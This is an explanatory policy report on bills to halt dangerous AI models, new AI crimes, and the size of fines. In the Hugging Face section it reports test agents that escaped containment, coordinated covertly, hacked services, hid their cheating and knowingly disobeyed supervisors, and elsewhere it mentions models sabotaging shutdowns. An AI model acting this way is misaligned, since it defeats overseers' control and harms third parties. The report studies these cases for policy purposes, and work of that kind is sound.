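On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft has the same numerical thresholds as the FRONTIER Act but a shorter list of causes, which leaves out chemical and nuclear weapons. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, the risk would have to come from a cyberattack, the creation of a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's controls.

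Under the draft, Commerce would need an order from the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model, and no other federal agency or official could halt one. The reported descriptions of the draft mention no crime or fine for disobeying such an order. A separate crime may be unnecessary, because a company or executive who defied the judge could be prosecuted for contempt. That would be a fairly strong deterrent, since under *Walker v. City of Birmingham* (1967) a person who disobeys a court order usually cannot defend herself by arguing that the judge was wrong to issue it.

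The draft comes from a policy framework that Anthropic published in June. By then, the company no longer considered transparency sufficient, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. In 2024, Anthropic had asked California to wait for harm, or an imminent catastrophe, before acting against most unsafe conduct. The new draft keeps the idea of an imminent catastrophe but adds independent evaluators to look for one.

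### The AI Kill Switch Act and the Senate draft

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to shut their systems down and would allow the Secretary of Homeland Security to order them to use it. The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company earns at least $500 million a year from them.

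The Secretary could issue an order only after an incident outside structured testing. An incident could be unintended conduct that killed at least 10 people or caused $100 million in damage, but it could also be a model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, even if no harm resulted. Like SB 53, the bill leaves unclear whether an escape from a test, such as the one behind July's attack on Hugging Face, would count. It defines one kind of testing, red-teaming, as taking place "in a controlled environment", so the government could argue that the test had ended once the agents got out.

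Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that defied an order to halt a model could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, twice the bill's usual daily maximum per violation, but the bill creates no criminal offense. However, the attorney general could ask a court to enforce the order, and disobeying the court would be contempt. The company would also have to confirm to the Secretary that it had carried out the order, so an executive who falsely confirmed a shutdown could be prosecuted for making a false statement.

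| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can order a halt | Secretary of Commerce | Federal judge in Washington | Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Trigger | Imminent catastrophic risk | Imminent risk from a shorter list of causes | An incident outside testing |
| Court's role | Reviews final orders | Decides whether to halt the model | Reviews orders if the company asks within 60 days |
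| Civil penalty for defiance | $10 million per violation per day | None reported | $20 million a day |
| Crime | Up to 10 years in prison | None reported, but contempt applies | None, but contempt could follow |

Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz have worked on a separate bill, based on one that Thune and Klobuchar introduced in 2023. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* cites a Politico report that drafts would make companies legally responsible for mitigating harms from their models. It is unclear from this description whether the drafts would let the government halt a model or include prison terms.

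### An unreleased model that can attack a power grid

Suppose a company with $20 billion in annual revenue plans to release a model in ten days, and its engineers already use the model to write code. A licensed evaluator finds that the model can break into the control systems of several power grids and shut them down without human help. Such an attack could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage.

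Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator would have to decide whether the risk was imminent, which it probably would be with a release ten days away. The evaluator would then have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The bill does not require the company to wait during that time, so the company could release the model early without defying anyone. If the company's own framework ruled out such a release, it would risk a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

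Suppose the Secretary acts on the fourth day and bans both the release of the model and any use of it outside an isolated test environment. The company requests a hearing, but the chief executive tells the engineers to keep coding with the model because a competitor is catching up. After 20 days, the company could owe $200 million, assuming one violation a day. The chief executive would risk up to ten years in prison, as would any engineer who had read the order and kept using the model. Even if the company later won the hearing, they might still be prosecuted for what they did before it.

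Under Anthropic's draft, the evaluator would have the same 72 hours, counted from the end of its assessment. Commerce would then have to ask a judge to order a halt. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours in urgent cases, so this step might not add much delay if the draft leaves that power intact. The chief executive could be jailed for contempt if she told the engineers to continue after the judge ordered a halt, but telling them to continue before the ruling would not break an order.

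The AI Kill Switch Act would probably not help, because the evaluator made its discovery in a test and nothing had gone wrong outside the test. An unreleased model also earns no revenue, so the bill might not cover it.

### Objections and replies

The Secretary of Commerce is a political appointee whom the president can fire, and an order could badly damage a company that the White House disliked. This is a realistic worry for Anthropic. According to CNA, the Trump administration banned the company from the Pentagon in February, four months before making it suspend its most advanced models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary would have to give reasons and notify Congress within three days, and orders would expire. These protections would discourage abuse, but 45 days is a long time to keep a leading model off the market without a judge's involvement.

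The opposite complaint is that judges are not experts on AI and might hesitate while a dangerous model stays in use. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, CNA reported. Judges often rule on urgent technical disputes, though, and they could rely on the evaluator's report. A bill could combine the two approaches by letting the Secretary halt a model for a few days and requiring a judge's approval after that. This would also strengthen the case for prison, because anyone who kept disobeying the order would be defying a court as well as the Secretary.

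Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent evaluation of AI, welcomed the FRONTIER Act but wanted the government to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe was imminent. The bill lets the attorney general seek an injunction to make a company follow its own framework, but an evaluator's recommendations are not binding. A company has to report how it will respond to them, and it can apparently decline them without penalty. Fathom is right that this leaves a gap between nonbinding recommendations and an emergency order.

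ARI credited the sponsors for the power to halt a release but objected that the bill lets developers decide whether the benefits of releasing a high-risk model outweigh the danger. One reply is that requiring government approval for every release would take a large expert agency, which does not exist yet. That is no reason to let a company release a model while Commerce is considering an evaluator's warning. A short mandatory delay would prevent this without a general licensing system.

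The News International noted that a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion is high, and none of the AI incidents reported in 2026 came close to causing that much harm. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act. However, the government would not have to wait for a disaster under either proposal, because both concern the risk of such harm. The bigger problem is that an agent's escape may show that a company has lost control of its systems without showing that 50 people are in danger.

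Halting a model could also hurt people. If hospitals relied on it to schedule operations, an executive might think disobeying was safer. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary restrict only some uses, and the executive could ask for an exception, but 14 days is too long to wait if patients are at risk. The AI Kill Switch Act handles this better because it requires the Secretary to consider the danger of disrupting critical infrastructure when setting the rules for shutdowns.

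### Status in December 2026

Neither House bill appears to have left committee by December 2026. LegiScan shows that the House sent the FRONTIER Act to its energy and commerce committee and its science committee. Saxena reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and told an industry conference that his AI bills could be combined for a floor vote in December. PolicyRisk's *AI Kill Switch Act* lists Rep. Ted Lieu's bill as in committee too. Lieu wanted it passed before the end of 2026, according to his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026).

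No member of Congress appears to have introduced Anthropic's draft or the new Senate bill. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then will lapse and need to be reintroduced.

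## Bills that would create new AI crimes

Three proposals would punish people for building, running or releasing a dangerous AI system, even if they had never received an order or signed a statement. Two are before the US Congress, and the third is a Canadian bill that lapsed in January 2025. All three describe the forbidden conduct in general terms, so developers would have to work out for themselves whether their plans were illegal. By contrast, the FRONTIER Act would allow prison only for people who knew about an order to halt a particular model, and SB 1047's perjury clause covered only people who had made sworn statements.

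### The attack on Hugging Face

The sponsors of both American bills have pointed to an attack in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability. The models, running as agents, escaped an environment that was supposed to be isolated and exploited a series of weaknesses in Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI reported on 21 July that its agents were responsible, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later found that more than 1,200 agents had coordinated through an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had carried out the attack. The agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

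OpenAI later admitted that the agents had also accessed four other services. Anthropic and Meta disclosed break-ins by their own models, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

Existing hacking law does not fit this kind of attack well. Most offences in the main federal statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), require intentional access to a computer without authorisation. Another covers sending out harmful code, but only if the sender intends the damage. No one at OpenAI appears to have wanted the agents to enter Hugging Face's systems. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that current law is hard to apply when no human intended the hack, according to a Taiwanese report by 葉 (2026), *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*.

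### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senator Josh Hawley, who chaired that hearing, wrote the AI Agent Accountability Act with Senator Chris Murphy to fill this gap. It would extend the CFAA to the operators and developers of AI agents.

Accounts of the bill differ on what an operator must have known. MeriTalk reports that the CFAA would apply to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes computer hacking damage or loss". MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that Hawley wrote that users would be liable if they deployed agents "in a reckless way". According to 葉, the operator must know that the agent will cause the damage.

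Suppose an accountant tells an agent to collect invoices from her suppliers' websites, and the agent guesses a password to get into one of them. She knowingly ran the agent, so under MeriTalk's wording her guilt would depend on whether the agent was reckless. In criminal law, being reckless means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and no court has worked out how to apply that to software. Under Hawley's description, she would be guilty only if she had been reckless herself, for example by ignoring a warning that the agent had done this before. If the law required her to know that the agent would cause damage, she would almost certainly be innocent.

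The test for developers became broader as the bill took shape. In late September, Hawley said prosecutors could charge companies that knew their agents were capable of crimes and failed to create reasonable safeguards. The bill he and Murphy announced also covers developers that only "had reason to know" what their agents could do. This change mainly affects small companies that build agents on somebody else's model and never check them. It matters little for frontier developers because they routinely test their models' hacking skills and so know about them. A case against a frontier developer would mostly be about whether its safeguards were reasonable, so a jury might convict it for carelessness.

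American law sometimes punishes executives for failures they did not intend. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to fix the problem. A federal appeals court relied on the same principle in 2016 when it upheld three-month jail sentences for two egg company executives after a salmonella outbreak. Those convictions were for misdemeanours under food law, whereas Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to "face prison time for the damage done by their products".

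Hawley said his proposal would raise criminal penalties, but the published accounts include no figures, so it is unclear how long the prison terms could be. The CFAA currently allows up to five years for a first offence of recklessly causing damage through intentional unauthorised access, and up to ten years if the hacker intended the damage. Both maximums apply only if the harm is serious enough, and $5,000 of losses in a year meets that threshold.

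The bill would also create civil liability for developers, which conflicts with the CFAA. That law already lets victims sue hackers, but it bars lawsuits over the negligent design of software. Congress would need to change that rule or write an exception for agents. MeriTalk reports that state attorneys general could sue to block hacking by agents, while 葉 describes a power to prosecute. MeriTalk's version is more plausible, because state officials do not normally prosecute federal crimes.

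### Whether the bill would have reached OpenAI

The US Constitution forbids Congress from making conduct criminal after the fact, so prosecutors could not use the bill against OpenAI for the July attack. The bill probably would have applied if it had been law at the time.

OpenAI was both the developer and the operator of the agents. Hugging Face must have spent money investigating the attack, which counts as a "loss" under the CFAA. OpenAI also knew that its agents might be able to hack, because it was testing their hacking skills. A prosecutor would therefore only have to prove that OpenAI's safeguards were unreasonable, and could argue that it should have kept the more than 1,200 agents it was testing off the internet more reliably. California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of earlier escapes. Ignoring them may have been reckless, while missing them looks more like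 carelessness. The developer rule, unlike the operator rule, might cover both.

OpenAI could reply that isolating the agents was a safeguard and that nobody could have watched them all. At the September hearing, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often do too much work too quickly for people to supervise in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). His testimony could help OpenAI show that its monitoring was normal for the industry. It could also help the prosecution, because a company that cannot supervise so many agents can run fewer.

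Convicting an individual would be harder, because the people who had reason to know about the agents' abilities may not have been responsible for the safeguards.

### Arguments about the bill

Hawley defends the bill by arguing that AI agents are products. According to MeriTalk, he thinks a company that warns its product might escape control should have to answer for any damage. This is a good argument for making companies pay, but a weaker one for prison. Manufacturers often pay damages for defective products, but prosecutors rarely charge anyone unless the company knew about the defect or hid it.

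RedState's *Chinese Hackers Pose As Former White House Official to Target AI Experts* (2026), an opinion piece, objected that liability would discourage AI development during a race with China. Like Ball in the SB 1047 debate, it compared an AI developer to the maker of a robber's getaway car. That comparison works better for human hackers who use AI than for the Hugging Face attack, in which the AI acted without a human attacker. At the hearing, an executive from the security firm Dragos described a model that had guided attackers into a water facility's control network, where they attempted more than 2,800 credential attacks. Those attackers are already guilty under existing law, and it is debatable whether the model's developer should be too.

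Developers would have trouble knowing in advance whether their safeguards were reasonable. Some failures would be obvious, such as connecting a hacking agent to the internet with no monitoring. But no agreed standard exists for containing agents, and a company that followed common practice could still lose in court after a bad accident. Legislators could reduce this problem by protecting developers who follow a published standard, or by limiting prison to those who knew their safeguards were inadequate.

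The uncertainty is greatest for companies that publish their models' weights, because users can remove the safeguards afterwards. If courts decided that a removable safeguard is not reasonable, publishing the weights of any model that can hack could become a crime. 葉 reported that more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to ban such models.

On the morning of 1 October, Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) described Hawley's legislation as upcoming. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported that the senators had introduced it by that evening. The bill does not appear to have advanced since. Hawley's position puts him at odds with the White House and much of his own party.

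### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further than Hawley and Murphy. Their bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing an advanced system and get its approval before releasing one.

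The sponsors changed their description of superintelligence between announcing the bill on 3 September and unveiling it on 23 September. The earlier description is in a one-page summary from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The later one is in a press release in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

| | 3 September | 23 September |
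|---|---|---|
| Compared with humans | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance | Exceeds human cognitive performance |
| Breadth | "A broad range of domains or tasks" | "Most domains" |
| Systems that someone could easily modify to reach this level | Included | Not mentioned |
| Alternative test | Able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Able to destroy or disempower humanity |

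The first version might have covered existing models. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on the day of the first announcement, and people were soon arguing about whether it matched human abilities. The second version is narrower, but it still does not list the domains or specify whether the comparison is with an average person, an expert or a large team.

A company that tests a new model in 100 professional fields and finds that it beats specialists in 45 might conclude that the model is legal. A prosecutor who used a different list of fields, or compared the model with ordinary people, might find that it wins in 70. The Supreme Court held in *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983) that a criminal law must define an offence clearly enough for ordinary people to understand what it forbids. A court might find this definition too vague, at least for systems near the boundary.

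The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", according to Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). These include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. Almost any chatbot can write a convincing lie if asked, so the ban could cover products that millions of people already use unless the bill's text defines deception narrowly.

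Supporters could reply that companies that follow the process would rarely have to guess, because the pause and the approval process would stop them long before they reached superintelligence. But if the law relies on that process, it would be simpler to make it a crime to develop an advanced system without approval, since a company always knows whether it has a permit.

### Who could go to prison

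According to the sponsors' summary, the penalties would apply to "any person or entity" that tries to violate or get around the bans and the pause. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would have to dissolve and permanently stop doing business, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* describes the prison term more narrowly, as applying to "certain company decisionmakers" and to unaffiliated individuals who violate the law recklessly. Under that reading, a junior engineer at a large lab would probably not face prison, but a hobbyist who built a banned system alone could. Companies could also forfeit the assets and intellectual property involved.

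A recklessness requirement would protect someone who had no idea that her model might be superintelligent. It could also give a company a reason to limit its testing, because results from every field might show that its executives knew the risk, while a company that tested only coding could claim ignorance. The bill would let the new department monitor frontier systems throughout development, which would make deliberate ignorance harder.

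The 20-year maximum matches the penalty under 18 U.S.C. 832 for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The sponsors say it is similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, but the main nuclear offence, in the Atomic Energy Act, carries 25 years to life in prison for illegally helping to develop an atomic weapon.

AI developers would also have less warning than bomb makers that they were about to break the law. People who build a nuclear bomb know what they are building, and the Atomic Energy Act defines an atomic weapon partly by its purpose. But a company might train a model to write software and discover afterwards that the model can also outperform humans at most other things.

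### Support and opposition

Several people the ban would affect support it. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. If they are right, it makes no sense to wait until someone is hurt before acting.

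The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that also worries about superintelligence, praised the sponsors but did not endorse the ban, calling for "a more measured approach". Casar said others had objected that the United States should not pause without an international agreement, which the bill would instruct the government to seek. President Trump said in September that his administration would "only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

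MeriTalk dates the bill's introduction to 3 September, but the sponsors were still calling it "forthcoming" that day. They released the text on 23 September, and the bill was in committee when Tom's Guide described it. The sponsors argued that Democrats should make it a top priority if they won back control of Congress.

### Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act

In June 2022, before ChatGPT existed, Canada's government proposed making it a crime to release a dangerous AI system. The proposal was in the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a larger privacy and data bill, Bill C-27. Most of the act would have regulated only "high-impact" systems, but its most serious offences would have applied to every AI system.

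Section 39 would have criminalized making an AI system available without lawful excuse while knowing, or being reckless about whether, its use was likely to cause serious physical or psychological harm to a person or substantial damage to a person's property. The offence applied only if the system actually caused such harm or damage. Summaries of the act often leave out this condition, which makes the offence much narrower than the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The section also covered people who released a system intending to defraud the public and cause someone substantial economic loss, if the loss occurred.

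Canadian prosecutors can bring many charges either on indictment, the procedure for serious cases, or by summary conviction, a simpler process. The act's maximum penalties depended on which procedure they chose.

| | Section 39, on indictment | Section 39, summary | Breach of the act's ordinary duties, on indictment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | C$25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue, whichever is greater | C$20 million or 4 per cent | C$10 million or 3 per cent |
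| Individual | Five years less a day in prison, a fine set by the court, or both | Two years less a day, C$100,000, or both | A fine set by the court; no prison |

The odd-looking maximum of five years less a day is just below the point at which Canada's constitution guarantees a jury trial.

A developer would have found this offence easier to understand than a ban on superintelligence, because serious injury is a familiar idea in criminal law. Recklessness also has a settled meaning in Canada, where the Supreme Court held in *Sansregret v. The Queen* (1985) that a reckless person sees the danger and goes ahead anyway. A developer who had honestly overlooked a risk would therefore not have been guilty.

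The word "likely" would have caused more trouble, because the act did not specify whether it meant likely to harm a particular user or likely to harm someone among all users. Suppose a company's tests suggest that its companion chatbot will push one user in a million into serious self-harm, and 50 million people use it. Harm to any particular user is extremely unlikely, but about 50 people will probably be hurt. If harm across all users counted, the makers of many popular products would have had to rely on the "lawful excuse" exception, which the act did not define. So would the makers of a medical system that harmed a few patients while saving many more.

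The offence would probably not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its agents rather than making them available, and the main victim was a company. It would have fitted misuse of a released model better. If a terrorist used such a model to build a weapon, the developer could have argued that the terrorist caused the deaths. But under the Canadian case *R. v. Maybin* (2012), another person's deliberate act does not always break the chain of causation, especially if that kind of harm was foreseeable.

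Supporters of the act included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who urged Parliament to pass it quickly. An Amazon executive told the parliamentary committee studying the bill that its criminal provisions could discourage innovation. Many critics also complained that the government had left the term "high-impact system" to be defined in later regulations, but this did not affect section 39, which did not use the term.

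Critics could also have questioned whether Canada needed the new crime. Criminal negligence already covers reckless disregard for others' lives or safety, and the maximum sentence is ten years in prison if someone is injured and life if someone dies. Section 39 would mainly have added psychological harm and property damage, and it would have made clear to AI companies that releasing a system could be a crime.

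The bill was still in committee when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau had Parliament prorogued on 6 January 2025, which ended all unfinished government bills. Evan Solomon, who became Canada's first minister for artificial intelligence that May, said the country had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation. His government does not appear to have proposed the offence again.

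## How large the fines are for companies of this size

The maximum fine for one violation of California's SB 53 is $1 million, which a company with $70 billion in yearly revenue takes in about every seven and a half minutes. OpenAI's revenue may now be that high. Whether such a fine can change a company's behaviour depends on how many violations a court counts, how likely the company is to get caught and what it gains by breaking the rule.

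### The maximum fines compared

Most American legislators have chosen fixed sums for fines. SB 1047 instead used a share of the cost of training the model, and the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses a share of the company's worldwide revenue.

| Law | Maximum for a first violation | Maximum for a later violation | Basis | What counts as one violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10 per cent | 30 per cent | Market cost of the computing power used to train the model | Not defined; the final text required harm or an imminent threat |
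| SB 53 (California) | $1 million | $1 million | Fixed sum | A missing or inadequate document, banned statement, unreported incident or breach of the company's own framework; no rule for repeats |
| RAISE Act as passed, June 2025 | $10 million | $30 million | Fixed sum | Any breach of the act's main section, including an unsafe release; no rule for repeats |
| RAISE Act as amended | $1 million | $3 million | Fixed sum | Same four kinds of breach as SB 53; no rule for repeats |
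| SB 315 (Illinois) | $1 million | $3 million | Fixed sum | Same four kinds, plus a missed audit; no rule for repeats |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher | Same | Worldwide turnover in the previous financial year | Not defined; the duration of a breach affects the amount |

New York State Senate's *S. 8828* and Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* both set a higher maximum for a "subsequent" violation without defining when a violation counts as subsequent. Suppose an attorney general sues over five breaches at once. The company could owe up to $13 million if the second breach counts as subsequent, but at most $5 million if a court must penalise the company before any breach can count as subsequent.

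Fixed fines also lose value over time. The final text of SB 1047, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), would have adjusted its $100 million training-cost threshold for inflation every year, and its fines would have risen with the cost of training. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a large developer, but it need not recommend changes to the $1 million limit.

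Under SB 1047, a developer whose model cost $1 billion to train would have faced a fine of up to $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one, compared with $10 million and $30 million for a $100 million model. The final text also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It did not specify whether the fine for such a model would depend on the cost of the fine-tuning alone or also on the cost of the original training. If it depended on the fine-tuning alone, the maximum for a first violation could have been barely above $1 million.

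### The EU's fines

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. Every provider must document its models, and providers of the most powerful ones must also test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The act presumes that a model is in the most powerful group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

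The European Commission, the EU's executive body, enforces these rules. Under Article 101, it can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently:

- breaches the act's rules for these models;
- ignores a formal request for documents or information, or answers it with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- fails to carry out a measure that the Commission has requested, such as reducing a risk or withdrawing a model from the market;
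- refuses to give the Commission access to a model for an evaluation.

The limit is 3 per cent of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. The act's higher limit of 7 per cent is for banned uses of AI, such as social scoring.

The fine must be proportionate, and the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the company has made, including those in the EU's voluntary code of practice. Before deciding, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings and lets it respond. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

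The duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose these fines until 2 August 2026. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. No fine under Article 101 appears to have become public by December 2026, which is unsurprising after four months because EU investigations of technology companies often take more than a year.

### Fines measured in revenue

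OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish full accounts, so outsiders rely on leaks and occasional announcements. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), published in late September, cited unnamed sources, and OpenAI did not respond when Reuters asked about the figure. Six weeks earlier, reports had put the company's revenue at just over $40 billion a year. Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relied on a single source for its figure for the end of July.

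These figures are run rates, usually a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve. A fast-growing company's run rate is much higher than its revenue over the past year. Alphabet, which owns Google, publishes audited accounts and reported more than $400 billion in revenue for 2025, which is $1 million in less than 80 seconds.

The next table shows how long a company would take to bring in revenue equal to each fine. The first column uses revenue of $500 million a year, the level above which a company counts as a large developer in all three states.

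| Fine | At $500 million a year | At $40 billion a year | At $70 billion a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 17.5 hours | 13 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| $3 million | 2 days | 39 minutes | 23 minutes |
| $10 million | 7 days | 2 hours | 75 minutes |
| $30 million | 22 days | 6.5 hours | 4 hours |
| $100 million | 73 days | 22 hours | 12.5 hours |
| $300 million | 219 days | 2.7 days | 1.6 days |

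SB 53's $1 million fine is trivial for OpenAI whether its annual revenue is $40 billion or $70 billion. The uncertainty about its revenue matters far more for the EU's fines, which are limited to 3 per cent of turnover, or about 11 days of revenue for a company of any size. At $70 billion, the limit would be $2.1 billion. But the limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year. OpenAI's run rate passed $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News' *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026), so its revenue for the whole year must have been lower. If the Commission had fined OpenAI in late 2026, the maximum would therefore have been less than $600 million.

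### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that people break a rule when they expect to gain more than they lose by doing so. For a company that cares only about money and does not mind risk, the expected loss is the chance of being caught multiplied by the fine. If the company gains $10 million from a violation and has a one-in-five chance of being caught, the fine has to exceed $50 million to deter it. Becker also pointed out that a higher fine can make up for a lower chance of being caught, and that raising a fine is cheaper for the state than hiring investigators.

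A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell developed this approach in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000). In their basic model, the best fine equals the harm divided by the chance of being caught, so that on average the company pays for the harm it causes. A company that gains more than the harm it causes will still go ahead, which counts as a good result in the model. Legislators who think that no commercial gain can justify a risk of mass casualties would instead want the fine to exceed the company's gain.

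Suppose a company with $70 billion in yearly revenue has promised in its safety framework to spend a final week testing its new model for dangerous biological knowledge, but skips the tests and launches a week early. The company takes in about $1.3 billion a week and expects the new model to raise that by 5 per cent, or $67 million. If half of the extra revenue remains after the cost of running the model, the company gains about $34 million by skipping the tests. If the chance of being caught is one in four, the fine would have to exceed $134 million for skipping them to lose money on average.

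| Law | Maximum fine for one first violation | Average cost at a one-in-four chance | Chance of being caught needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, amended RAISE Act, SB 315 | $1 million | $250,000 | Cannot deter, even if certain |
| RAISE Act as passed | $10 million | $2.5 million | Cannot deter, even if certain |
| SB 1047, June 2024 text, $1 billion model | $100 million | $25 million | 34 per cent |
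| EU AI Act, if last year's turnover was $70 billion | $2.1 billion | $525 million | 1.6 per cent |

The 5 per cent increase and the one-in-four chance are invented, and the gain could be much smaller. Many customers would have bought the same service a week later, and a week's head start is worth little if no competitor is close behind. But even if the company were certain to be caught, a $1 million fine would outweigh the gain only if the launch raised revenue by less than about 0.15 per cent.

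SB 53 looks better by Polinsky and Shavell's standard. A one-in-four chance of a $1 million fine costs the company $250,000 on average, which covers the expected harm if skipping the tests adds less than a one-in-4,000 chance of a $1 billion accident. Some skipped tests probably add less risk than that. But for a $100 billion accident, the added risk would have to be below one in 400,000.

The EU figure in the table is also higher than the fine a company would probably face, because regulators rarely impose the maximum. In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that caps fines for a first breach at 10 per cent of worldwide turnover. Each fine was less than 0.2 per cent of the company's yearly revenue, or about a seventieth of the maximum. A fine at the same fraction of the AI Act's limit would be roughly $30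 million for a company with $70 billion in turnover, which is less than the gain in the example even if the company were certain to be caught. The Commission might well treat a danger to life more severely than it treated Apple's app store rules, but it has no enforcement record on AI yet.

Legislators can also raise the chance of violators being caught, as Illinois's audits should from 2028. Illinois puts the penalties into a fund held by the attorney general, and SB 1047 would have put them into a law enforcement fund. This may help pay for more cases, but it also gives the enforcer a financial reason to sue. New York and Illinois charge large developers for the cost of running the system, so the agencies that receive the developers' reports depend less on the state budget.

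A very small fine could even encourage the conduct it is meant to deter. *A Fine Is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) studied day-care centres in Haifa that began fining parents who collected their children late. Lateness rose and stayed high after the centres dropped the fine, apparently because parents had come to see lateness as something they could pay for. Companies are very different from parents, and a lawsuit from the attorney general is much more embarrassing than a late fee, but an executive who treats $1 million as the price of an early launch would be reasoning the same way.

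### Whether many violations add up

A company that skips a test may also lie about it several times. A court might count each lie as a separate violation, although SB 53 does not specify this. But in the example above, it would take 134 violations at $1 million each to remove the profit, and the attorney general would struggle to find that many in one launch.

Fines from different states can also add up. The duties in the California, New York and Illinois laws apply in addition to duties under other laws, and the rules are similar enough that one false statement on a company's website could break all three. Once Illinois's framework rules apply in 2028, a first false statement about compliance could cost $3 million across the three states, and a later one could cost $7 million, which is 53 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $70 billion a year.

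Illinois also lets a developer follow an equivalent federal law instead of the state's own rules, if the state has approved that law. Breaking the federal law then also violates the Illinois act, so a single failure could bring both federal and state penalties.

Under the FRONTIER Act's daily penalties, a company that skipped the promised tests could owe $1 million a day until it ran them. After 134 days, the maximum penalty would match the amount needed in the example. This assumes a skipped test counts as a continuing violation after the launch, which the company would probably dispute.

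Older consumer protection laws are probably the most promising way to multiply penalties, because the fine for each violation is small but the number of violations can be very large. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties for the deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If a developer misled half a million Californian subscribers about its safety testing, and each subscriber counted as one violation, the penalty at the same rate would be $625 million. That is more than three days of revenue for a company earning $70 billion a year.

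This works only for deception, and only if the court accepts that the claims were likely to mislead potential customers. A company that skipped a test and said nothing about it would have breached its framework once, or perhaps a few times.

### Whether reputation and lawsuits cost more

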